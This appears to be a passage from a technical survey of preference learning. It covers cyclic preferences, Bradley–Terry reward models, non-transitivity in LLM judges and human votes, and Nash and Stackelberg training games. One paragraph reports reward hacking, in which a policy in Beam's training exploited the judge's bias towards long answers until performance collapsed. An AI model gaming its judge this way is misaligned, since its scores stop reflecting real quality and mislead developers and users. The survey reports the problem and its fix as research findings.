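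In broader related work, *RewardUQ* (2026) compares designs for reward models that report their uncertainty, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty in training the policy, estimating it from ensembles or by prompting a language model. Such estimates are hardest to trust when the policy most needs them, which is when its responses no longer resemble the training data. Pan and colleagues calibrate their ranges on held-out examples from that data and acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable in this situation. Wang and colleagues' interface responds to it by asking people for new comparisons.

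## Cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent

When annotators' preferences form a cycle, no utility function fits them. Collecting more comparisons can't fix this, though it can correct a reward model that has too little data.

A utility function requires transitive preferences, but a group's preferences can be cyclic even if every member's are transitive. A group's preference is usually measured by the pooled win rate, the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The cycle is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who formalised the problem in the eighteenth century, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the problem to Ramon Llull's writings on church elections some five hundred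 years earlier.

### Three consistent annotators

Suppose three annotators each rank three responses, and none of them contradicts themselves:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Each response beats the next with a pooled win rate of two thirds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this requires a utility gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each pair. The three gaps would have to add up to $3 \ln 2$, or about 2.08. But for any utilities at all,

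$$\big(U(A)-U(B)\big) + \big(U(B)-U(C)\big) + \big(U(C)-U(A)\big) = 0.$$

Training still returns an answer. A's wins over B push its score up, its equally frequent losses to C push it down, and the same happens to B and C. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss, compared with a model that predicts the true win rates, is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057$$

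nats per comparison, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

A different link function wouldn't help, since no numbers satisfy $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$. Scoring several criteria and adding them up wouldn't help either, because the total is still one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes this point about several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), which uses the same three-person example, suggests using only one person's preferences to keep the Bradley–Terry assumption valid. Even that may fail, because someone who compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three, can produce the same cycle alone.

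If the annotators also make mistakes, the majorities still form a cycle, but it is harder to detect. Suppose each annotator assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in their own order and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A then beats B with probability 0.73 for two annotators and 0.12 for the third, which averages to 0.53. The excess loss falls to about 0.0015 nats.

### When a utility function can match every majority

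Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, a utility function can score A above B whenever a majority prefers A to B exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

The argument above proves one direction. For the other, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response must beat all the rest. Otherwise, we could start at any response, keep moving to one that beats the current one, and eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the others.

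Checking every group of three options is enough to rule out cycles of any length. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. This shortcut relies on the assumption that there are no ties, because if A ties with C and B ties with D, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three.

The theorem covers only the order of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model must also match the win rates, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that it can do so if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. The earlier example, with win rates of 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 70% for A over C, contains no Condorcet cycle, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to $1.10 + 1.10 - 0.85 = 1.35$, so no Bradley–Terry model can match all three win rates.

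Training can also get the ranking wrong when majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majorities then rank the responses A, B, C. But if each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so it puts B first, with an average win rate of 64% to A's 60%. This is a rounded version of an example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, where annotators notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences.

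### How likely cycles become

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every division of annotators among these rankings is equally likely, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of divisions produce a cycle. Three annotators who rank at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%. But ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so three random annotators would produce about 6.7 cyclic groups on average.

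Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. It approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. (A later paper by Dong, Yu and Poupart describes this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is incorrect.)

The result assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses, drawn independently of the other annotators' rankings. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely, so the annotators have no shared standard of quality. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator draws a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the next from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must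 stay within a fixed range as responses are added.

The theorem doesn't show that the preferences of a large population usually contain cycles. Under the Luce model, a random annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities $\ln \lambda_i$, so a utility function fits the population perfectly. The cycles come from the small panel, whose majorities on nearly equal responses can go either way by chance. Adding responses within a fixed range of weights creates more pairs of nearly equal responses. If we instead keep a fixed set of responses with different weights and add annotators, the cycles disappear.

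Strict rankings are also unrealistic. In the Chatbot Arena votes that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analyses, 31% of comparisons were ties.

The number of responses matters for language models, which can write an enormous number of replies to any prompt. But a single cycle among a million responses means only that no utility function matches every majority preference. Training mostly depends on ranking the best responses correctly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the fourth first, so it still identifies the best response despite the cycle.

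### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model can give two responses different scores only if it represents them with different features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that these features therefore determine which preference cycles affect the model.

They illustrate it with the three-response cycle and two yes-or-no features. A includes an example, B cites a source, and C does both. A model given only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it must predict 50% for that pair, when C actually wins two thirds of the time. B loses to A as often as it beats C, so B appears to tie with responses that include an example. Equal scores therefore fit all the comparisons as this model represents them. A model given both features can distinguish all three responses, but no scores can reproduce the full cycle.

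Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss of any utility function into two parts. Let $p$ be the pooled win rate for a pair, and let $p_\phi$ be the average win rate over all pairs that look the same under the representation $\phi$. Then

$$L(U) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta U))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

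where $L^*$ is the loss of a model that knows every win rate. The embedding loss measures the distinctions that the representation throws away. The agreement cost measures how badly a single score fits the distinctions that remain. For pairs of different responses in the example, the two representations give:

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
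| Example and source | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

As a representation gains features, Dong and colleagues' lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the one on the agreement cost rises. The same division holds for DPO, with its implicit utility in place of $U$. In their tests on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every case as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

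They conclude that the largest representation can be a poor choice. The decomposition doesn't support this by itself. A reward model doesn't have to use extra features, so if each representation contains the previous one, as they assume in their theory, enlarging the representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss. Any rise in the total loss must come from how they fitted or restricted the scores in the experiments. In the DPO experiments, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses instead of fitting them again. Large representations may still overfit when data are scarce, but that would be a separate problem from cycles.

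They also examine a loop that alternates between fitting the reward model and shifting the responses towards higher scores. Neither part of the loss has to fall from one round to the next, and in a ten-round synthetic run the total rose. The loop can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score. This seems to be due more to the update than to cycles, since without a penalty the loop would keep shifting probability as long as any scores differed.

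Cycles rarely show up in ordinary training data because most responses appear in only one comparison. Without three responses that have all been compared with each other, a contradiction can arise only through features that different responses share.

### How often language-model judges contradict themselves

Most measurements come from language models, which are much cheaper to question repeatedly than people and which often serve as annotators. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the responses of three chatbots to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three other judges on long answers to questions. These are the shares of groups of three whose comparisons broke transitivity:

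| Judge | Material | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% |

A judge that compared three chatbots by tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles only slightly less often. GPT-4-Turbo produced them most often when the three chatbots were about equally good.

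*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. It counts every response that belongs to a cycle of any length, and treats a tie as a link in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the last one beats the first. All seven then belong to a cycle, so this measure gives 100%, although only 5 of the 35 groups of three are cyclic. The figure is therefore not comparable with those in the table.

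### Noise, position bias or something else?

One objection is that a cycle may just result from chance errors in a few close comparisons, or from a judge favouring whichever response it reads first.

Many of the cycles come from position bias, the judge's tendency to change its preference when the order of the two responses changes. Xu and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, order changed at least one of the three preferences for more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17–44% fewer cycles than choosing the order at random. But some cycles remained even for instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three preferences in both orders. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

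Chawla and colleagues tested the noise explanation more directly. They had seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They gave each model every pair in four wordings and in both orders, and sampled its answers repeatedly.

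If choices come from a single utility for each item plus independent noise, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues measured how far win rates fell short of this on average, and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets where the win rate depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was too large for noise to explain. When they repeated the test separately for each wording and order, every result was significant at the 5% level.

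The size of the effect varied widely. After subtracting what noise would produce, the typical shortfall was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The test also detects more than cycles. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the preferences fail the test without forming a cycle. And the simulations use average win rates in place of utilities, which Chawla and colleagues justify with an approximation that works best when the items' utilities are close together. The claim that no single utility function could explain the data, whatever the link function, is therefore a little stronger than the test supports.

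Some contradictions were clear, though. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself, like the three annotators' rankings. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking.

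A contradiction that survives every control does not necessarily reflect a value. When cities are ranked by population, Denver is 19th, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in some of its inferred rankings and 41st in the dominant one. A utility function that removed this disagreement would lose no useful information. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell in the same way whether a cycle reflects a mistake or a real conflict between standards.

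### What human votes show

Among these studies, the best evidence about people comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which analyzes Chatbot Arena votes. It covers 32 chatbots and 15,001 votes, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. It splits the log-odds for all pairs into a part that a utility function can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

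The cycles appear to be real but small. The best utility function loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. The corrected loss is roughly a sixtieth of the loss in the three-annotator example, and about the loss from a cycle in which each response beats the next 52% of the time.

These votes compare chatbots, not responses to a single prompt, and pooling over prompts can hide cycles or create them. For example, Xu and colleagues found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements on individual instructions, but none among 20 chatbots after averaging over instructions and both orders of presentation. Pooling over voters can also create a cycle that no individual voter has. A proper measurement would have the same people compare at least three responses to each prompt, in all pairs and more than once.

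### What a few cycles cost

A small cycle costs very little in predictive accuracy. If the log-odds around a group of three add up to $C$, the best fit can only spread the error, leaving about $C/3$ on each pair. When the win rates are all near $p$, the excess loss per comparison is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\left(\frac{C}{3}\right)^2.$$

Because the error is squared, a cycle with win rates of 55% adds about 0.005 nats to the loss, less than a tenth of what a cycle with win rates of two thirds adds.

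Practical comparisons also suggest that cycles do only modest harm. When Yu and colleagues removed the comparisons responsible for cycles, about a fifth of the data, before training a judge, its agreement with people improved by only 0.6%. Xu and colleagues found that cycles made chatbot rankings depend on which chatbot served as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank with every opponent. They then compared every pair of chatbots and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for response length, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per chatbot therefore worked well despite the cycles, as long as it was based on all the pairs.

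Leaving out pairs can do more damage. In the three-annotator example, suppose the dataset has no comparisons of C with A. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the other two pairs perfectly and gives A a utility $2 \ln 2$ higher than C's. It predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two thirds of the annotators prefer C. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reference model that gives each response the same probability, the optimal policy produces A 57% of the time and C only 14%. Leaving out a different pair would make a different response the most likely. The training loss would not reveal the error, because the model fits the remaining comparisons perfectly.

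With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the scores are equal and the policy keeps the reference model's probabilities for the three responses. This is reasonable for a perfect cycle, but it means the outcome depends on the reference model. A model of pairwise preferences can represent the cycle, but it needs many more evaluations. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Even with the cycle represented, no single response is the right choice, because two thirds of the annotators would prefer another. Methods that train a policy to win comparisons therefore let it give each of the three some of the time.

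## Training a model to win comparisons instead of maximising a utility

A policy that varies its answers can win at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy, even when preferences form a cycle. Researchers take the definition of such a policy from game theory and train models towards it with nearly the same algorithms as before, using win rates instead of a learned utility.

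### The preference game

In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and an annotator picks the better response. If $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the pooled win rate of response $y$ over $y'$, policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ with probability

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can win more often by changing only its own policy. This game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. That policy is a von Neumann winner, as Wang and colleagues define the term, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy.

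A von Neumann winner exists even when preferences are cyclic, as long as policies may choose responses at random. If one player has to announce its policy first, the other can copy it and win half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with random choice allowed, the order of announcement makes no difference. Some policy must therefore win at least half the time even against an opponent that knows it in advance.

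The von Neumann winner is the response with the highest utility if a Bradley–Terry utility fits the win rates and the policy can produce any response. Otherwise, solving the game can give a different answer from maximising a utility.

### A cycle with one lopsided pair

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so if every annotator had a consistent ranking, the percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so some individual annotators must have cyclic preferences.

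If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a utility of about 0.42, C a utility of 0 and B a utility of about −0.42. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time and that C beats B 60% of the time, although majorities prefer C to A and B to C. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this utility always answers A.

At the equilibrium, with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, each response must win exactly half the time, or a rival could gain by switching to one that wins more. For A, the gains against B have to cancel the losses against C, so $0.4b = 0.1c$. For C, the gains against A have to cancel the losses against B, so $0.1a = 0.1b$. The solution is one sixth each for A and B, and two thirds for C. These are the win rates of each policy:

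| Policy | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C | Against an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Always C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The equilibrium wins at least 50% of comparisons against any rival, and in this example it wins exactly 50%. Always answering A wins only 40% against a rival that answers C. But a developer who only wants to beat a fixed competitor, such as a model that gives the three answers equally often, would do better with A.

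The equilibrium's proportions are also strange. If A beat B only 60% of the time, each response would get a third. Raising that figure to 90% halves A's share, even though A now wins more comparisons. B becomes too risky to play often, and because B is the response that beats C, C's share rises to two thirds. This makes sense against a rival that adapts, but a person asking for help is not a rival. A sixth of users would get B, although nine out of ten annotators prefer A to B. When each user sees only one answer, always giving A seems at least as easy to defend.

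A better argument for the equilibrium is that it doesn't depend on which pairs the developer collected. If the dataset had no comparisons of A with B, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank B first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, avoids this problem in the ideal case, because extra comparisons of one pair don't change its estimate for another. They accept that with limited data a preference model also depends on the comparisons it was trained on, and if none of them were of A with B, its prediction for that pair would be a guess.

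### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, assuming no pair of responses is tied, the equilibrium always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If some response beat A, a rival could gain by switching to it, so always giving A can be an equilibrium only if A beats every other response. An equilibrium that mixes responses uses at least three, because with only two it would always give the one the majority prefers.

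A cycle therefore does not guarantee that the equilibrium will vary its responses. In the earlier example, where all three members of a cycle lose narrowly to a fourth response, the equilibrium always gives the fourth. An equilibrium can also leave out a member of a cycle, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a four-response cycle, where the only equilibrium gives three responses with equal probability and never gives the other.

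Training a model to win comparisons can fail to respect diverse preferences, although researchers often present it as a way to do so. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes two options that each suit half the population. A small error in a reward model tips the policy almost entirely towards one option and leaves half the people unsatisfied. The equilibrium has a similar problem if the preference model wrongly estimates the split as 51 to 49, because it then always gives the option that the model estimates the majority prefers.

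Munos and colleagues' example, with three responses in a cycle, is more favourable to the equilibrium. When the three kinds of annotator are nearly equal in number, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of about a third and shifts only slightly as the population changes, while the policy with the highest average utility jumps from one response to another. A KL penalty would also smooth out this jump, so the two approaches differ most when developers use little or no penalty.

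Liu and colleagues argue that mixing should be common, because the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses, and with larger panels the rate approaches $1/n$. Like their result on cycles, this applies to a fixed panel judging many responses of similar quality, not to a large population.

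The equilibrium always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, while a Bradley–Terry fit can give the highest utility to a response with more total wins. The fit's choice isn't always a mistake. In another of their examples, two annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and three annotators rank them 3, 1, 2. The equilibrium selects response 3, which beats each of the others by three votes to two, although two annotators rank it last. The fitted utility is highest for response 1, which no annotator ranks last.

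### What a win rate leaves out

Maximising win rate and maximising average utility can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues also note. The gamble from the discussion of link functions gave the best response 9% of the time and the worst 91% of the time, and its average utility was slightly higher than that of the middle response. But it beats the middle response in only $0.09 \times 0.99 + 0.91 \times 0.40 \approx 45\%$ of direct comparisons, because win rate counts every win equally, however much better the winning response is.

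The same applies across prompts. A policy that wins on 60% of prompts and gives dangerous advice on the rest scores the same as one that is slightly better 60% of the time everywhere. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) address this by replacing the average win rate with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They prove that a model can still train against itself in the changed game. In their experiments, safety improved without a significant fall in the win rate. The measure is still calculated from win probabilities, so it shows where a policy loses but not how much each loss matters.

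### Each update still needs a number

Munos and colleagues first fit a preference model, which can start as a prompted language model, and then add a KL penalty for each player. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, but it can be far from the original one. In the example with A, B and C, if the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and $\lambda = 0.1$, the equilibrium is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C.

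Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps. It creates an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference model, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\lambda}.$$

It then moves from this blend towards the responses that beat it most often:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}.$$

A language model has too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical version samples. The policy writes $y$, the opponent writes $y'$, and the preference model estimates the probability that $y$ wins. The update is

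$$\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \lambda \log \tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient. The win probability takes the place of the utility, and $\tfrac12$ serves as the baseline.

Swamy and colleagues do without a separate opponent in their method, self-play preference optimisation. The game is the same for both players, so if they start with the same policy and follow the same rule, they stay identical and one copy is enough. Their program goes through these steps:

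1. The policy produces a trajectory.
2. The program compares it with 10 to 100 recent trajectories and takes the average result as its return.
3. It divides that return equally among the steps.
4. A standard algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

For a language model, the comparisons have to be between responses to the same prompt, so the program must sample several responses each time.

In both methods a response has one number at any given moment. What has gone is the fixed utility, because the number depends on the policy's current opponent. In the example, if the policy plays against itself, the rewards are:

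| Current policy | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 70% A, 10% B, 20% C | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training first favours A, but once A is common, C earns more reward, and once C is common, B does. The model's average reward against itself is always 0.5, so developers need an outside opponent or test to track progress.

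The first row ranks the responses in the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a utility function can nearly represent the preferences, the first step from the reference model matches RLHF where each response's utility is its average preference over the reference model's responses. The second step makes the main correction for cycles. If real cycles are as small as the Chatbot Arena votes suggest, two steps may capture most of the benefit.

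### From single responses to whole trajectories

The same idea works for step-by-step tasks. Wang and colleagues make two independent copies of the MDP and give each player control of one. Neither player sees the other's copy. Only the final reward connects them, and it is the probability that an annotator prefers the first player's trajectory to the second's. This is a Markov game, a multi-player version of an MDP. They prove that either player's equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner in the original problem.

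If the annotator's choice depends only on the final states, single-player algorithms are enough. Each player runs an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, where the transitions are fixed but an opponent may change the rewards between episodes. After each episode, an annotator compares the two final states. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets 0, and earlier steps earn no reward. If each algorithm's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best fixed policy) is at most $\beta\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes, Theorem 12 guarantees a policy within $\epsilon$ of a von Neumann winner after $16\beta^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

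Text generation meets the final-state condition automatically, because the final state contains the whole response. But for algorithms that treat each state separately, $\beta$ grows with the number of states, which is enormous for text. The scheme also needs a new comparison for every episode. Wang and colleagues' interface for learned utilities avoided this by reusing information from earlier comparisons. In the game, a developer would need a learned preference model to get a similar reduction in comparisons.

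### Do win rates work better than scores?

Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a reward model that they kept retraining during the run, using simulated control tasks. Both methods could request new comparisons at any time. On small problems with cyclic preferences, self-play came close to the exact equilibrium, while the reward model usually led to a policy that always chose one option. Self-play also matched or beat the reward model when a true reward decided every comparison. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, self-play did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages noise over many comparisons, but this version of self-play had no learned model to do that.

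Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results:

| Training | Win rate against the initial model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | 50% |
| Nash-MD, best setting | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Training only to beat the initial model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is from the best of six mixtures of the current policy and reference model, and the worst won only 28.4% of comparisons against RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show which approach is better, since they tuned neither carefully and the reward and preference models may differ in quality. Oddly, the policy in the last row was trained to beat the initial model but beat it less often than the others did. Perhaps win rates near 100% leave too little difference between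 responses to learn from.

More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used comparisons inside GRPO to train a language model. A judge compared each response with a fixed "anchor" response and picked one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour. The order of presentation was the same for all responses to a prompt, so that position bias would cancel within the group. This worked better than having the judge score responses one at a time, which compressed the scores in each group into about a quarter of the range. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo compression alone, so the harm presumably came from lost distinctions between responses or from noise that the division magnified.

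Reward hacking still occurred with comparisons. In the first version of Beam's training, performance on an internal test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. The final version included a penalty to offset the judge's bias towards long answers, and performance improved throughout training. The internal test predicted a 56.5% win rate for Beam over another model, GLM 5.2, and the win rate with human raters was 56.3%.

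However, Beam's method is not a preference game, because each response has a fixed score as long as the anchor stays the same. That score is a utility function, so it can't represent a cycle. The reward changes with the policy only if the program compares responses with each other. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that does this by comparing every pair of responses to a prompt and using each response's win rate as its reward.

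In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) isolates the effect of training on win rates by computing them from an ordinary reward model's scores. It compares every two images in a group by score and trains on each image's win rate. Training directly on the scores made the images drift towards a dark style, and using win rates from the same scores greatly reduced this. The improvement can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because comparing images by a single score never produces a cycle.

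One likely cause is that win rates limit the effect of a very wrong score. In Pan and colleagues' example, one bad answer's inflated score gave a good answer a negative advantage. With win rates, the bad answer gets 1, the good one 2/3, and the other two 1/3 and 0. The good answer's advantage rises from −0.15 to +0.45, while the bad one's falls from 1.66 to 1.34. Training now makes the good answer more likely, though it still reinforces the bad one most.

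Judges that read two responses at once aren't always more accurate either. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) reports that judges trained with GRPO to reason before judging did substantially worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. One pairwise version scored 64.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 53.7% on mathematics. An existing pairwise model also generalised less well overall than the reward model. The paper suggests that pairs of responses are rarer in pretraining data and harder to evaluate than single responses.

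The experiments therefore give good reasons to use relative scores within a group, but little evidence that representing cyclic preferences improves language models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the game itself. It reports that its version of Nash training consistently beat both RLHF and earlier Nash methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of computation. But the method also adds deliberate exploration, so its lead over RLHF can't be attributed to the game alone.

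### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Training repeats pairwise evaluation for every group of responses. Comparing every pair in a group of 8 takes 28 evaluations, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. *IRPM* (2026) gives this computation as a reason to train a judge that scores single responses. Comparing each response only with an anchor also reduces the number to 8, but the model is then maximising a fixed utility again.

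Convergence is also harder because simple updates can keep circling the equilibrium, as the table of changing rewards suggests. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee is for the average of all the policies produced during training, and deploying that average would mean storing them all. In practice they kept the policy that did best in validation. Nash-MD's guarantee covers the final policy, whose KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most $8/(\lambda^2(T+1))$ after $T$ exact updates. With $\lambda = 0.1$, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates.

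*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), compares how many updates various methods need to get within $\delta$ of an equilibrium. The number grows as $1/\delta^2$ for several methods and as $1/\delta$ for some newer ones. They prove that optimistic multiplicative weights, which adjusts each update by anticipating the opponent's next move, needs only about $\log(1/\delta)$ updates after an initial phase. This method reaches the equilibrium of the original game without a KL penalty.

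That result assumes an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. Chen and colleagues call this assumption natural, but it seems unrealistic for language. An equilibrium would never include gibberish that loses to every sensible answer, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that response. The guaranteed speed also falls with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, which would be tiny if the policy gave every possible text some probability.

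These rates assume that the win rates are known. Nan and colleagues show that a standard iterative method can fail to learn them, because it only compares responses that the current policy already tends to write. On one problem they construct, the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as $e^{1/(4\lambda)}$, which is about 12 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 70 billion for $\lambda = 0.01$. Online DPO has the same weakness under the Bradley–Terry model. They remove the exponential growth by training a second policy to find responses that the first one handles badly.

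### Taking turns instead of moving at once

Even an exact equilibrium may give different answers to the same question. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) argues that this makes it a poor fit for uses where consistency matters. The paper proposes a game with turns, in which a Leader answers the prompt and a Follower reads that answer and tries to improve on it. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to beat. Without a KL penalty, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomises.

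In the example, the Follower would answer A with C, C with B, and B with A. The Leader would choose A or C and be indifferent between them, since each wins 40% of the time against its best reply, while B wins only 10%.

Repeated revision can also return to an earlier answer. If the Leader starts with A, three revisions can produce C, B and then A again, with a majority preferring each answer to the one before. Pásztor and colleagues see this as an advantage because the user sees all the plausible answers in a few tries and can choose one, though it is less helpful to a user who wants a single answer.

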